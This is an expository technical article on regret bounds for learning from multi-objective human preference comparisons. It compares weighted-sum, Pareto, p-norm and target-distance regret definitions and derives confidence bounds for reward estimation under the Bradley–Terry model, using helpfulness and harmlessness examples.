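# Regret bounds for learning from multi-objective human preference comparisons

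## Background on comparisons, objectives and regret

Preference learning trains a machine learning system, most often a language model, on people's judgements about which of two outputs is better. In the multi-objective form, people judge each pair once for each objective, which is a quality such as helpfulness or harmlessness. A regret bound is a proven limit on how far an algorithm learning from these judgements can fall short of the best it could have done, given the amount of data.

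Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen alongside their blood-pressure tablets. One answer explains which tablets interact with ibuprofen and suggests a dose for occasional use. The other says to take none until a pharmacist has checked the prescription, and lists symptoms that need a doctor's attention. A labeller (the person or system that supplies comparisons) can fairly easily say that the first answer is more helpful and the second more cautious. Ranking them overall is harder, because it depends on how much helpfulness to give up for a given amount of caution, and two sensible doctors may disagree about that.

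In *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023), physicians compared pairs of answers to 1,066 consumer medical questions. One answer in each pair was written by a physician and the other by Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2. The physicians judged each pair on nine separate questions, such as "Which answer omits more important information?", and could declare a tie. They favoured the model on eight of the nine, but it did worse on inaccurate or irrelevant content, which a single overall vote would have hidden.

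Researchers ask for per-objective comparisons because people find them easier to make. For example, two papers are easier to rank on novelty or clarity than as wholes (Xiong and Singh, 2025, *Projection Optimization*). Separate comparisons are also meant to spare labellers from settling conflicts between objectives case by case. For this reason, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023, *Safe RLHF*) had crowdworkers rank the same two answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In their example, the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, and the complete, well-organised response wins on helpfulness while the refusal wins on harmlessness.

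Overall votes can also omit much about any one objective, whether or not per-objective labels are more reliable. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) compares 26,804 overall choices by clinicians with the clinicians' separate ratings of the same kinds of answer. The model with the highest preference score received failing marks for harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, while Llama 3.3, close to the bottom on preference, received them in 6.8%. The models did not all face the same cases, so these figures do not rank them by safety, but they do make it hard to infer safety from a preference score.

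### From comparisons to rewards

To learn from labels, an algorithm needs some assumption about what produces them. The usual one starts from a reward, a hidden number $r_i(x,y)$ for how good answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is on objective $i$. Labellers never report this number. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, assumes that it governs the odds of their choices:

$$P_i(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_i(x,y_1) - r_i(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

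The left side is the chance that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ on objective $i$. Equal rewards give 50%. A reward difference of 1 gives $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and no finite difference gives 100%.

Suppose the full answer about ibuprofen has rewards of 3 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, and the cautious answer has rewards of 2 and 3. Then labellers prefer the full answer in 73% of helpfulness comparisons and the cautious answer in 88% of harmlessness comparisons. Suppose also that labellers asked for an overall comparison average the two rewards, and that the Bradley–Terry model holds for the average. The full answer then scores 2 and the cautious answer 2.5, so the cautious answer wins 62% of the time. If labellers instead put two-thirds of the weight on helpfulness, the scores are equal and each answer is equally likely to win an overall comparison,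 even though the answers differ on both objectives.

The formula contains only differences between rewards, so comparisons cannot fix a reward's zero point. Rewards of 103 and 102 produce the same labels as 3 and 2. Adding a constant to every answer's reward changes no ranking when there is one objective, but it can matter when there are several, for instance under a rule that depends on whichever objective has the lowest reward. Xiong and Singh address this by assuming a known policy whose expected reward on each objective equals a known constant.

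A reward difference of 1 means that labellers agree 73% of the time, so it measures how consistent their preferences are rather than how important the difference is. A trivial flaw that everyone notices can produce a larger reward difference than a dangerous one that labellers often miss.

Real labelling schemes do not always fit the Bradley–Terry model either. *BeaverTails* (2023) also ranks responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. In its harmlessness ranking, a response free of all 14 listed categories of harm always ranks above a response with at least one. For the model to give that ordering probability 1, the difference in reward would have to be infinite. The model is best treated as a convenient approximation, and any error it introduces carries over to the theorems that rely on it.

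### The policy and the KL penalty

A policy $\pi$ is a rule giving the probability of each output in each situation. A language model is a policy that, given a prompt $x$, produces answer $y$ with probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. Training on preferences starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually a model that developers have fine-tuned on example answers, and shifts probability towards answers with higher reward.

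Developers rarely want to push this as far as it will go, because the learned reward is only an estimate and is least trustworthy for answers unlike those that labellers saw. They therefore charge the policy for departing from the reference. For a single reward $r$, the regularised objective is

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

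Here $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts. The first term is the expected reward, and the second is the KL penalty, with strength $\beta > 0$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence in the penalty is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over answers $y$ drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they become more different.

The policy that maximises $V$ has a closed form, which Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give as

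$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

with $Z(x)$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Each answer keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Take two answers that the reference policy produces equally often, with a reward difference of 1. At $\beta = 1$ the best policy gives the better answer 73% of the time. At $\beta = 10$ it does so 52.5% of the time, and at $\beta = 0.1$ almost always. The starting point matters as well: if the reference policy produces the better answer once in a thousand times, then at $\beta = 1$ the best policy still produces it less than three times in a thousand. "Best" in what follows means best after the penalty, so a policy with no regret at all may still give the worse answer quite often.

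### One step or many, offline or online

Most theory about language models uses a one-step setting. The policy receives a prompt and produces two complete answers, a labeller compares them, and the next prompt doesn't depend on anything that came before. In reinforcement learning, the study of learning to act from rewards, this is a contextual bandit problem. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payouts and has to find the good ones by playing, and the context (here, the prompt) may change which machine is good.

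The many-step setting, such as a robot crossing a room, is a Markov decision process. The learner starts in some state, takes an action and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and action. It repeats this for a fixed number of steps, and the resulting sequence of states and actions is a trajectory. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which labellers compare whole trajectories rather than individual steps. In each episode the learner runs its current policy once and a fixed reference policy once, and the chance that a labeller prefers the first trajectory depends on the difference in total reward. The learner also has to discover how actions change the state, which a language model in the one-step setting does not. A bound for many steps therefore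 covers a more general problem, and learning usually takes more data.

The source of the data matters just as much. In offline learning, the algorithm has a fixed set of $n$ comparisons for each objective and cannot request more. Its success depends on coverage, which is how well those comparisons span the outputs that a good policy would produce. If every stored pair compares two cautious answers, the data provide almost no information about full answers, however large $n$ is. In online learning, the algorithm works in rounds $t = 1, \dots, T$. In each round it generates answers with its current policy $\pi_t$, receives labels on them and updates the policy. It can then seek the comparisons it lacks, but it may act badly in any round where it tries an uncertain answer. Chen and colleagues describe this tension between exploring and exploiting as the central difficulty of online learning.

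### Regret with a single objective

Online learning calls for a measure that counts the cost of learning as well as its outcome. Let $\pi^{*}$ be the policy that maximises $V$. The cumulative regret after $T$ rounds is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[V(\pi^{*}) - V(\pi_t)\big].$$

An algorithm that uses a policy with a value 0.5 below the best for 40 rounds, and the best policy for all other rounds, has a regret of 20. Since $V$ is an expectation, each term in the sum excludes the randomness of individual answers and cannot be negative.

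Offline learning produces one policy $\hat\pi$ at the end, which is evaluated by its suboptimality gap, $V(\pi^{*}) - V(\hat\pi)$. Whether this gap or cumulative regret is the relevant measure depends on who sees the answers during training. If only paid labellers see them, a bad answer during training harms nobody, so the final gap is the relevant measure. If the system learns from its users while serving them, cumulative regret is relevant because it measures the loss to those users.

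Regret is sublinear when it grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, so that $\mathrm{Reg}(T)/T$ tends to zero. Many of the bounds in this field are of order $\sqrt{T}$. If the constant is 1, regret of $\sqrt{T}$ is 10 after 100 rounds, an average shortfall of 0.1 per round, and 100 after 10,000 rounds, an average of 0.01. An algorithm whose shortfall stayed at 0.1 per round would have a regret of 1,000 after 10,000 rounds.

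Regret is averaged over prompts, so a small value can include a large shortfall on a few of them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, labellers would pick the better of two answers whose rewards differ by 0.01 only 50.25% of the time. But a policy with an average shortfall of 0.01 could match the best policy on 99 prompts in 100 and fall short by a full unit on the last. This limits the usefulness of a regret bound for harmlessness, where rare bad cases are often the whole concern.

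Chen and colleagues show that a bound on cumulative regret also yields a bound on a single policy. The learner stores the policies from all $T$ rounds and picks one uniformly at random. The expected gap between this policy and the best one equals the expected regret divided by $T$. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its mean, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ the gap is at most the expected gap divided by $\delta$. For example, if the expected regret is 100 over 10,000 rounds, the chosen policy is within 0.1 of the best with probability at least 90%.

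The constant in front of $\sqrt{T}$ deserves as much attention as the rate. Chen and colleagues prove that the regret of one online method, value-incentivized preference optimization, is at most of order $e^{2r_{\max}+r_{\max}/\beta}\sqrt{\kappa dT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $r_{\max}$ caps the size of the rewards, $d$ is the number of features from which the algorithm computes them, and $\kappa$ measures how far a policy used for calibration is from the reference policy. Even with $\kappa = d = r_{\max} = 1$, a penalty strength of $\beta = 0.1$ makes the exponential factor about 163,000, so the bound on average regret per round drops below one unit of reward only after some 26 billion rounds. The algorithm may well do far better, since an upper bound describes the worst case. A later refinement for the simpler bandit problem avoids the exponential factor but has a slower rate,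 $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, or about $T^{0.52}$ at $\beta = 0.1$, which is a good trade for any number of labels that people could realistically supply.

### More than one objective

With $m$ objectives, each policy has a reward vector of $m$ expected rewards, and each of two policies may be better than the other on some objective. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. Ignoring the KL penalty, the full answer about ibuprofen has the vector (3, 1) and the cautious answer has (2, 3), so each is better on one objective. A third answer with the vector (2, 1) would not be Pareto optimal, because each of the other two matches it on one objective and is better on the other.

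Pareto optimality rules out only policies that could be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. Dai and colleagues point out that a model that refuses to answer can count as safe while being unhelpful. A policy of refusing everything is therefore Pareto optimal if no other policy is as safe.

The commonest way to choose among Pareto optimal policies is a weighted sum,

$$r_w(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\, r_i(x,y), \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i = 1,$$

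which turns the problem back into one with a single reward. When every weight is positive, a policy that maximises the expected weighted sum must be Pareto optimal, because any policy that gained on one objective without losing on another would have a higher sum. A weight of zero breaks the argument, since losses on that objective then cost nothing.

In the ibuprofen case, the full answer scores higher when helpfulness has more than two-thirds of the weight, and the cautious answer scores higher when helpfulness has less. At exactly two-thirds they tie, as does every policy that picks between them at random. No weights make an even mixture, with its more balanced vector of (2.5, 2), the single best policy. Someone who wants that balance needs a different aggregation rule (a formula that turns a reward vector into one number). Because the shortfall that counts as regret depends on the rule,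 the literature contains competing definitions of regret for several objectives.

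## What regret means when there are several objectives

Regret has four common definitions when there are several objectives, and a policy can have zero regret under one and large regret under another.

Suppose the two objectives are helpfulness and harmlessness, and there are three policies. Their reward vectors, with helpfulness listed first, are (0.9, 0.1) for policy A, (0.1, 0.9) for policy B and (0.4, 0.4) for policy C. To keep the arithmetic simple, there is no KL penalty, and every answer from a policy earns exactly that policy's rewards. The learner may also use a mixture policy, which draws one of several policies at random and follows it. The even mixture of A and B has the expected reward vector (0.5, 0.5), which is better than C on both objectives.

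The reward vector of policy $\pi$ is $S(\pi) = (S_1(\pi), \dots, S_m(\pi))$. When there is a KL penalty, Xiong and Singh subtract it from every entry.

### Weighted sums

Given weights $w_i$ that add up to one, regret under a weighted sum is

$$\mathrm{Reg}_w(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i S_i(\pi) - \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i S_i(\pi_t)\Big].$$

The single-objective theory applies directly. With equal weights, A, B and their mixture all score 0.5 and C scores 0.4, so C has a regret of 0.1 per round. With 70% of the weight on helpfulness, A scores 0.66, the mixture 0.5, C 0.4 and B 0.34.

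No choice of weights makes C the best. If helpfulness has weight $w$, A scores $0.1 + 0.8w$ and B scores $0.9 - 0.8w$. These add up to 1, so one of them is always at least 0.5, while C always scores 0.4. Elahi, Kocaoglu and Ghasemi (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Multi-Objective Bandits*, use almost the same example, with arms (options) at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). They point out that if a deployed system must later score at least 0.3 on both objectives, only the balanced arm qualifies. A learner that had been maximising a weighted sum would have had little reason to try it.

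Someone also has to choose the weights. Xu and Klabjan (2023), in *Pareto Regret Analyses in Multi-objective Multi-armed Bandit*, object that a choice can be optimal under one formula and have large regret under another. Policy A has no regret when helpfulness has 70% of the weight, but its regret is 0.32 per round when helpfulness has 30%.

### Pareto regret

Pareto regret avoids the choice of weights. The Pareto gap of a policy is the largest amount by which some policy beats it on every objective at once, and Pareto regret adds up the gaps:

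$$\Delta(\pi) = \max_{\pi'}\,\min_{i}\,\big[S_i(\pi') - S_i(\pi)\big], \qquad \mathrm{Reg}_{P}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta(\pi_t).$$

The gap is never negative, because $\pi'$ can be $\pi$ itself. Xu and Klabjan trace the measure to Drugan and Nowé (2013).

None of A, B and C dominates another, so each has a Pareto gap of zero when compared only with the other two. If mixtures also count as competitors, C's gap rises to 0.1, because an even mixture of A and B beats it by 0.1 on both objectives, while A and B still have no gap. Whether Pareto regret is zero therefore depends on which competitors are included, and the bandit papers discussed here include only single arms.

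If one policy beats another by $\varepsilon$ on every objective, it also beats it by at least $\varepsilon$ on any weighted average. As Elahi and colleagues note, the Pareto gap is therefore never larger than the weighted-sum regret. A bound on weighted-sum regret for any one choice of weights is thus also a bound on Pareto regret. The converse is false, since B has no Pareto gap but has a weighted-sum regret of 0.32 per round when helpfulness gets 70% of the weight.

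### Nonlinear aggregation rules

To favour balanced policies, Xiong and Singh use the weighted $p$-norm, which comes from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision:

$$f_p(z) = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i z_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad p \le 1,$$

for positive rewards $z_i$. At $p = 1$ this is the weighted sum. As $p$ falls, the lowest entries count for more, and as $p$ tends to $-\infty$ the formula tends to the minimum, $\min_i z_i$. Regret under a rule $f$ is

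$$\mathrm{Reg}_f(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\max_{\pi} f(S(\pi)) - f(S(\pi_t))\Big].$$

With equal weights, A scores 0.5 at $p = 1$, 0.4 at $p = 1/2$, 0.3 in the limit $p \to 0$, 0.18 at $p = -1$ and 0.1 under the minimum. C always scores 0.4 and the even mixture always scores 0.5, because each has two equal entries. A therefore beats C when $p$ is above one half, ties with it at one half and loses below, so choosing $p$ is as much a value judgement as choosing the weights.

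These rules also depend on each reward's zero point, which comparisons cannot determine. If every helpfulness reward rises by 0.5, B's vector becomes (0.6, 0.9) and the even mixture's becomes (1.0, 0.5), so B now has the higher minimum, 0.6 compared with 0.5. Weighted-sum regret and Pareto regret depend only on differences between rewards, so the shift doesn't change them.

### Distance to a target set

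Instead of maximising a score, a developer can declare some reward vectors acceptable and measure how far a policy is from the nearest of them. Xiong and Singh define the target set, and the distance from it, as

$$W = \{z \ge 0 : f_p(z) \ge c\}, \qquad D(\pi) = \min_{z \in W}\,\lVert S(\pi) - z\rVert_2,$$

where $c$ is the required score. The corresponding regret adds up $D(\pi_t) - \min_\pi D(\pi)$ over the rounds. Other work uses target sets of winning probabilities instead of rewards.

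Suppose the target is at least 0.5 on both objectives, which is the minimum rule with $c = 0.5$. A meets the target on helpfulness but misses by 0.4 on harmlessness, so its distance is 0.4. B's distance is also 0.4. C misses by 0.1 on both objectives, so its distance is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.14$. The mixture is in the target set, so its distance is 0.

The table gives each policy's shortfall in a single round. The Pareto column compares each policy only with A, B and C, while the other columns also compare it with mixtures.

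| Policy | Reward vector | Weighted sum, equal weights | Pareto gap | Minimum rule | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0.1) | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | (0.1, 0.9) | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Even mixture of A and B | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Distance is closely related to regret under the rule that defines the target. Xiong and Singh show that when $p = 1$ and $c$ is at least as high as any policy can score, $D(\pi)$ equals the weighted-sum shortfall ($c$ minus the weighted sum) divided by $\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$. Under the minimum rule, a policy's distance lies between its largest shortfall on any one objective and $\sqrt{m}$ times that shortfall.

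If $c$ is set too low or too high, the distance to the target set can fail to identify the best policy. At $c = 0.3$, both C and the even mixture are in the target set, so both have distance zero, even though the mixture is better on both objectives. If $c$ is higher than any policy can reach, the closest policy may not have the highest score. For the minimum rule, Xiong and Singh show that the policy closest to the target set has a minimum of at least $c^* - (\sqrt{m}+1)\,|c - c^*|$, where $c^*$ is the best attainable minimum. With two objectives and an error of 0.05 in $c$, the loss is at most about 0.12.

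Their main reason for using distance is computational, since it lets them reduce a nonlinear trade-off to a sequence of weighted sums.

### Averaging before or after aggregating

The even mixture scores 0.5 under the minimum rule because the rule applies to its average rewards. But each of its answers comes from A or B, and the lower of that answer's two rewards is always 0.1. Taking the minimum for each answer before averaging gives the mixture a score of 0.1 and C a score of 0.4. C is then the best of all these policies, although no weighted sum selects it and the mixture has a higher average reward on both objectives.

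The choice is between $f(\mathbb{E}[r])$ and $\mathbb{E}[f(r)]$, where $r$ is the vector of rewards for one answer. The two are equal when $f$ is a weighted sum. When $f$ is concave, like the minimum or the weighted $p$-norm with $p \le 1$, Jensen's inequality gives $\mathbb{E}[f(r)] \le f(\mathbb{E}[r])$. The gap can be large when rewards vary between answers.

Research on reinforcement learning with several objectives has long distinguished the two orders. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes a policy that earns, on average, 1.5 times as much as another on both objectives. But the higher-earning policy scores zero under the aggregation rule in every episode, so anyone who will go through only one episode should prefer the other. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a company that processes many videos a day with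 a patient who has one course of treatment. The company can reasonably judge its process by average speed and power use, but the patient will never experience the average outcome.

When an episode has many steps, the rule can also apply at each step. Mertens and colleagues illustrate this with a work rota for three people who handle toxic substances. A large dose in one day can injure someone whose monthly total is low, and small daily doses can add up to a harmful total. They argue that a responsible employer has to track daily, monthly and long-run exposure together, and that existing methods optimise for only one of them. In the one-step setting each answer is a whole episode, so the only remaining choice is whether to aggregate before or after averaging.

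A chatbot's users are more like the patient. If someone who asks about ibuprofen gets a careless answer, an overcautious answer to another user doesn't make it safer. Xiong and Singh introduce the $p$-norm as a formula for the reward of a single response, but their theorems concern averages. Their target set applies to expected rewards, so a policy can meet the target even if every answer it gives favors some objectives at the expense of others.

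Aggregating each answer's rewards before averaging is easier in one respect. Since $f(r(x,y))$ is a single reward for answer $y$, maximising its average is a single-objective problem once the separate rewards are known. Xiong and Singh avoid this route because it requires an explicit reward model and a new round of training whenever the aggregation rule changes. That is a good reason for a developer who wants to try many rules without retraining for each one, but it does not make average rewards the right measure of harmlessness.

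### A good mixture can come from bad rounds

Suppose a learner alternates between policies A and B for 1,000 rounds, and the target is at least 0.5 on both objectives. Its policy is 0.4 from the target in every round, so its cumulative regret is 400 and grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Drawing one of the 1,000 policies at random and following it gives the even mixture of A and B, which is at distance zero from the target. A learner with linear regret can therefore produce a mixture with no suboptimality gap.

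Xiong and Singh describe their result as sublinear regret. Their theorems bound the gap $D(\tilde\pi) - D(\pi^*)$, where $\tilde\pi$ is the mixture of all the policies that the algorithm went through and $\pi^*$ is the policy closest to the target. In their online setting, the bound shrinks at the rate $1/\sqrt{T}$. It covers the gap of one final policy, not the sum of the gaps over the rounds. So when a system learns from its users while serving them, the theorem does not limit how many lopsided answers they receive.

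The implication does hold in the other direction. Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, study problems in which the quantity to maximise is a concave function of how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. A mixture's visiting frequencies are the averages of those of its component policies. A concave function of an average is at least the average of the function, so the mixture does at least as well as its components do on average. The same argument works for reward vectors. If $\bar\pi_T$ draws one of $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_T$ uniformly at random, then for a concave rule $f$

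$$\max_\pi f(S(\pi)) - f(S(\bar\pi_T)) \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{Reg}_f(T)}{T}.$$

The argument still holds with a KL penalty, because the divergence of a mixture from the reference policy is at most the average divergence of its components. For a weighted sum with no penalty, the two sides are equal, so the problem never appears with a single objective.

Lin and colleagues use this conversion to bound how many trajectories an algorithm needs to find a mixture within $\varepsilon$ of the best. One of their algorithms collects new trajectories for each policy and needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$. Another reuses old trajectories and needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$, apart from an error that depends on the class of policies. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, these are 10,000 and 100 trajectories, before constants and logarithms. Both algorithms know the concave function in advance and observe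 states and actions directly. They don't learn from human comparisons, so the work supplies the conversion from regret to a mixture but no rate for preference learning.

The alternating learner's regret of 400 can look like an artefact, because a learner that used the even mixture in every round would also produce about 500 answers from A and 500 from B, but with zero regret. The two differ only in whether the random choice between A and B counts as part of the policy. One response is to add up the rewards before measuring the shortfall, which treats the two learners alike. Xu and Klabjan do this for Pareto regret, comparing the learner's total reward vector with the total of each fixed arm. They study adversarial problems, in which an opponent may set the rewards in each round, so arms have no fixed average to compare.

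Pareto regret fails in the opposite direction when we move from rounds to mixtures, because it can be zero in every round even if the mixture is not Pareto optimal. For example, a fourth policy with the vector (0.6, 0.6) would not dominate A or B, so a learner that alternates between A and B would still have no Pareto regret in any round. After 1,000 rounds, though, the learner's total would be (500, 500), while the new policy would have earned (600, 600). Measured on totals, the Pareto regret is 100.

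### Fast rates for Pareto regret

Comparing vectors looks harder than comparing numbers, so one might expect Pareto regret to grow with the number of objectives. Guan and Xu (2026), in *Are Stochastic Multi-objective Bandits Harder than Single-objective Bandits?*, prove that it need not. For each objective, take the gap between the best arm and the runner-up, and let $g$ be the largest of these gaps. With $a$ arms and $g > 0$, their algorithm has an expected Pareto regret of order

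$$\frac{a \log T}{g},$$

and the number of objectives appears only in a term that vanishes as $T$ grows. If the gaps on two objectives are 0.001 and 1, the bound depends on the gap of 1, although learning the best arm for the other objective could take far longer. Guan and Xu also prove that no reasonable algorithm can improve on this order across all problems. Their proof uses cases in which every objective is a copy of the same one, so that the problem is really a single-objective bandit.

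The rate is so good because the algorithm only has to find an arm that is best on one objective. It observes the full reward vector of each arm it plays, as numbers rather than comparisons, and keeps a confidence interval for every arm on every objective. Once one arm's interval on some objective lies entirely above those of all the others, the algorithm plays that arm from then on. No other arm can dominate an arm that is the sole best on some objective. Xu and Klabjan had already shown that Pareto regret, measured on totals, is at most the regret on any single objective. A learner can therefore satisfy the bound by optimizing helpfulness and ignoring harmlessness altogether.

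In the example, A leads on helpfulness by 0.5 and B leads on harmlessness by 0.5. The algorithm settles on A or B, depending on which lead it confirms first, and is 0.4 from the target in every later round. *Balanced Sampling in Stochastic Multi-objective Bandits* (Xu, 2026) makes the same point with arms at (1, 0) and (0, 1), where a learner can play one arm almost exclusively and have no Pareto regret.

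Guan and Xu's experiments contain real cases of this. They treated music genres on Spotify as arms and six qualities, such as popularity and energy, as objectives. In one group of million-round tests, their algorithm had a Pareto regret of 0.69, against 1,198 for a method based on weighted sums. But when they measured how far each method's worst objective fell below that of the most balanced arm, their algorithm's total shortfall was about 223,000, against about 125,000 for the weighted-sum method. The two measures do not always conflict. In one group of tests on video recommendations, their algorithm did best on both, with a worst-objective shortfall of about 12 against 3,310 for weighted sums.

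A zero Pareto gap does not even imply Pareto optimality. Guan and Xu give the example of arms at (1, 1) and (1, 0). The arm at (1, 1) dominates the other, but they tie on the first objective, so the arm at (1, 0) has zero gap. If the objectives are helpfulness and harmlessness, a dangerous answer has zero Pareto gap when the alternative is a harmless answer that is equally helpful.

The same weakness means that adding objectives can make the guarantee less meaningful. Guan and Xu (2026) observe in *The Role of Coordinates in Pareto Regret for Adversarial Multi-Objective Bandits* that if all arms earn identical rewards on one objective, Pareto regret is zero for every policy. Adding the question "Is the answer in English?" to a labelling form would have this effect wherever all the answers are in English. Their optimal worst-case rate in the adversarial setting, which is at most of order $\sqrt{aT}$,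 also doesn't depend on the number of objectives.

Several other definitions of regret fix part of the problem. Elahi and colleagues count how often the learner picks a dominated arm, however small the gap, so each play of the arm at (1, 0) adds one to the regret whenever (1, 1) is available. They bound this count at order $\sqrt{T}$, provided that the learner can always use the data to distinguish between the remaining candidates for the set of Pareto optimal arms. Playing A for ever still adds no regret. Xu instead asks the learner to play all Pareto optimal arms equally often, and bounds the expected departure from equal play at order $\log T / T$ when small changes in the rewards would not alter which arms are Pareto optimal. This rules out playing A for ever, but playing the arms equally often is different from balancing the objectives. Playing A, B and C a third of the time each gives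 average rewards of about (0.47, 0.47), which is slightly worse on both objectives than playing only A and B.

If users can choose from a menu, the learner can offer several arms at once. *Top-k Pareto Bandits* (Gutowski, Chhel and colleagues, 2026) scores a set of $k$ arms by its hypervolume, the volume of reward vectors that at least one arm in the set matches or beats. Measured from (0, 0), A and B together cover an area of 0.17, while A and C cover 0.21, so the best pair includes C, the policy that no weighted sum would select. The paper defines regret as the shortfall from about 63% of the best set's hypervolume, the share that greedily adding one arm at a time is guaranteed to reach. This measure suits a recommender that shows a list, but a chatbot that gives one answer has to make the trade-off itself.

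## Estimating a reward for each objective from comparisons

Every definition of regret in the last section uses a policy's true rewards, which the learner has to estimate from comparisons. With $m$ objectives, it fits $m$ rewards, one to each set of labels. Xiong and Singh bound the error of each fit with a lemma that Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved for a single reward in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023).

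### Fitting one reward

Both papers assume that each reward is a linear function of $d$ known features:

$$r_i(x,y) = \theta_i^\top \phi_i(x,y).$$

Here $\phi_i$ maps a prompt and an answer to a vector of $d$ features, and $\theta_i$ holds one coefficient for each feature. For a language model, Zhu and colleagues suggest taking the features from a pretrained network with its last layer removed, so the learner has to estimate only $\theta_i$. Xiong and Singh also assume that the feature vector has length at most 1, that $\theta_i$ has length at most $B$, and that every reward lies between 0 and $B$.

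In the $j$-th comparison on objective $i$, labellers prefer an answer $y_j^+$ to an answer $y_j^-$. Let $u_j = \phi_i(x_j,y_j^+) - \phi_i(x_j,y_j^-)$ be the difference between their features. Under the Bradley–Terry model this outcome has probability $\sigma(\theta_i^\top u_j)$. The maximum-likelihood estimate $\hat\theta_i$ is the coefficient vector that makes the observed labels most probable, or equivalently the one that minimises the negative log-likelihood

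$$\mathcal{L}_i(\theta) = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log \sigma(\theta^\top u_j).$$

Suppose the only feature is whether an answer about ibuprofen states a dose, and each of 100 pairs contains one answer that does and one that doesn't. If labellers find the answer with the dose more helpful in 73 pairs, the estimated coefficient is $\log(73/27) \approx 0.99$, which reproduces this rate. If they find it more helpful in all 100 pairs, a larger coefficient always fits better, so the estimate is the largest value that $B$ allows.

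### How far off the estimate can be

The precision of the estimate depends on how the stored pairs differ. The covariance matrix of feature differences records this:

$$\Sigma_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} u_j u_j^\top.$$

For an error $e = \hat\theta_i - \theta_i^*$, where $\theta_i^*$ is the true coefficient vector, $e^\top \Sigma_i e$ is the average squared error in the estimated reward differences over the stored pairs. Writing $\lVert e\rVert_{M}$ for $\sqrt{e^\top M e}$, Xiong and Singh's version of the lemma is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

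$$\lVert \hat\theta_i - \theta_i^* \rVert_{\Sigma_i + \lambda I} \;\le\; K\left[(3+e^{B})\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}} + \sqrt{\lambda}\,B\right],$$

where $K$ is a universal constant and $\lambda$ is a small positive number. The coefficient vectors within this distance of $\hat\theta_i$ form the confidence region, an ellipsoid that contains the true vector with the stated probability.

The ellipsoid is narrow in directions where many pairs differ. Suppose harmlessness depends on two features, whether an answer states a dose and whether it lists warning signs. If 900 of 1,000 pairs differ only in the first feature and the other 100 only in the second, $\Sigma_i$ has 0.9 and 0.1 on its diagonal, and the ellipsoid is three times as wide for the second coefficient as for the first. If no pair differed in the second feature, only $\lambda$ would keep the ellipsoid finite. Xiong and Singh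 set $\lambda = 1/n$, so the last term of the bound is $B/\sqrt{n}$ and shrinks along with the first term. When coverage is poor, a small error on stored pairs does not ensure a good policy.

The error in estimating $d$ numbers from $n$ noisy observations usually scales as $\sqrt{d/n}$, because each of the $d$ directions contributes a squared error of order $1/n$. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, and doubling the number of features doubles the comparisons needed for the same error. Zhu and colleagues prove that no estimator can improve on this rate in general, since on the hardest problems with a given level of coverage, every method leaves the final policy with a gap of at least order $\sqrt{d/n}$.

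The factor $3 + e^{B}$ comes from comparisons with near-certain outcomes. The curvature of the negative log-likelihood determines how well the data distinguish the true coefficients from nearby ones. A comparison in which one answer wins with probability $p$ adds curvature in proportion to $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 when the two answers have equal rewards and about 0.0066 when the rewards differ by 5, so about 38 comparisons of the second kind add as much curvature as one of the first. For a difference of $B$, $p(1-p)$ equals $1/(2+e^{B}+e^{-B})$, which is at least $1/(3+e^{B})$. The lemma covers the case in which the rewards differ by $B$ in every stored pair.

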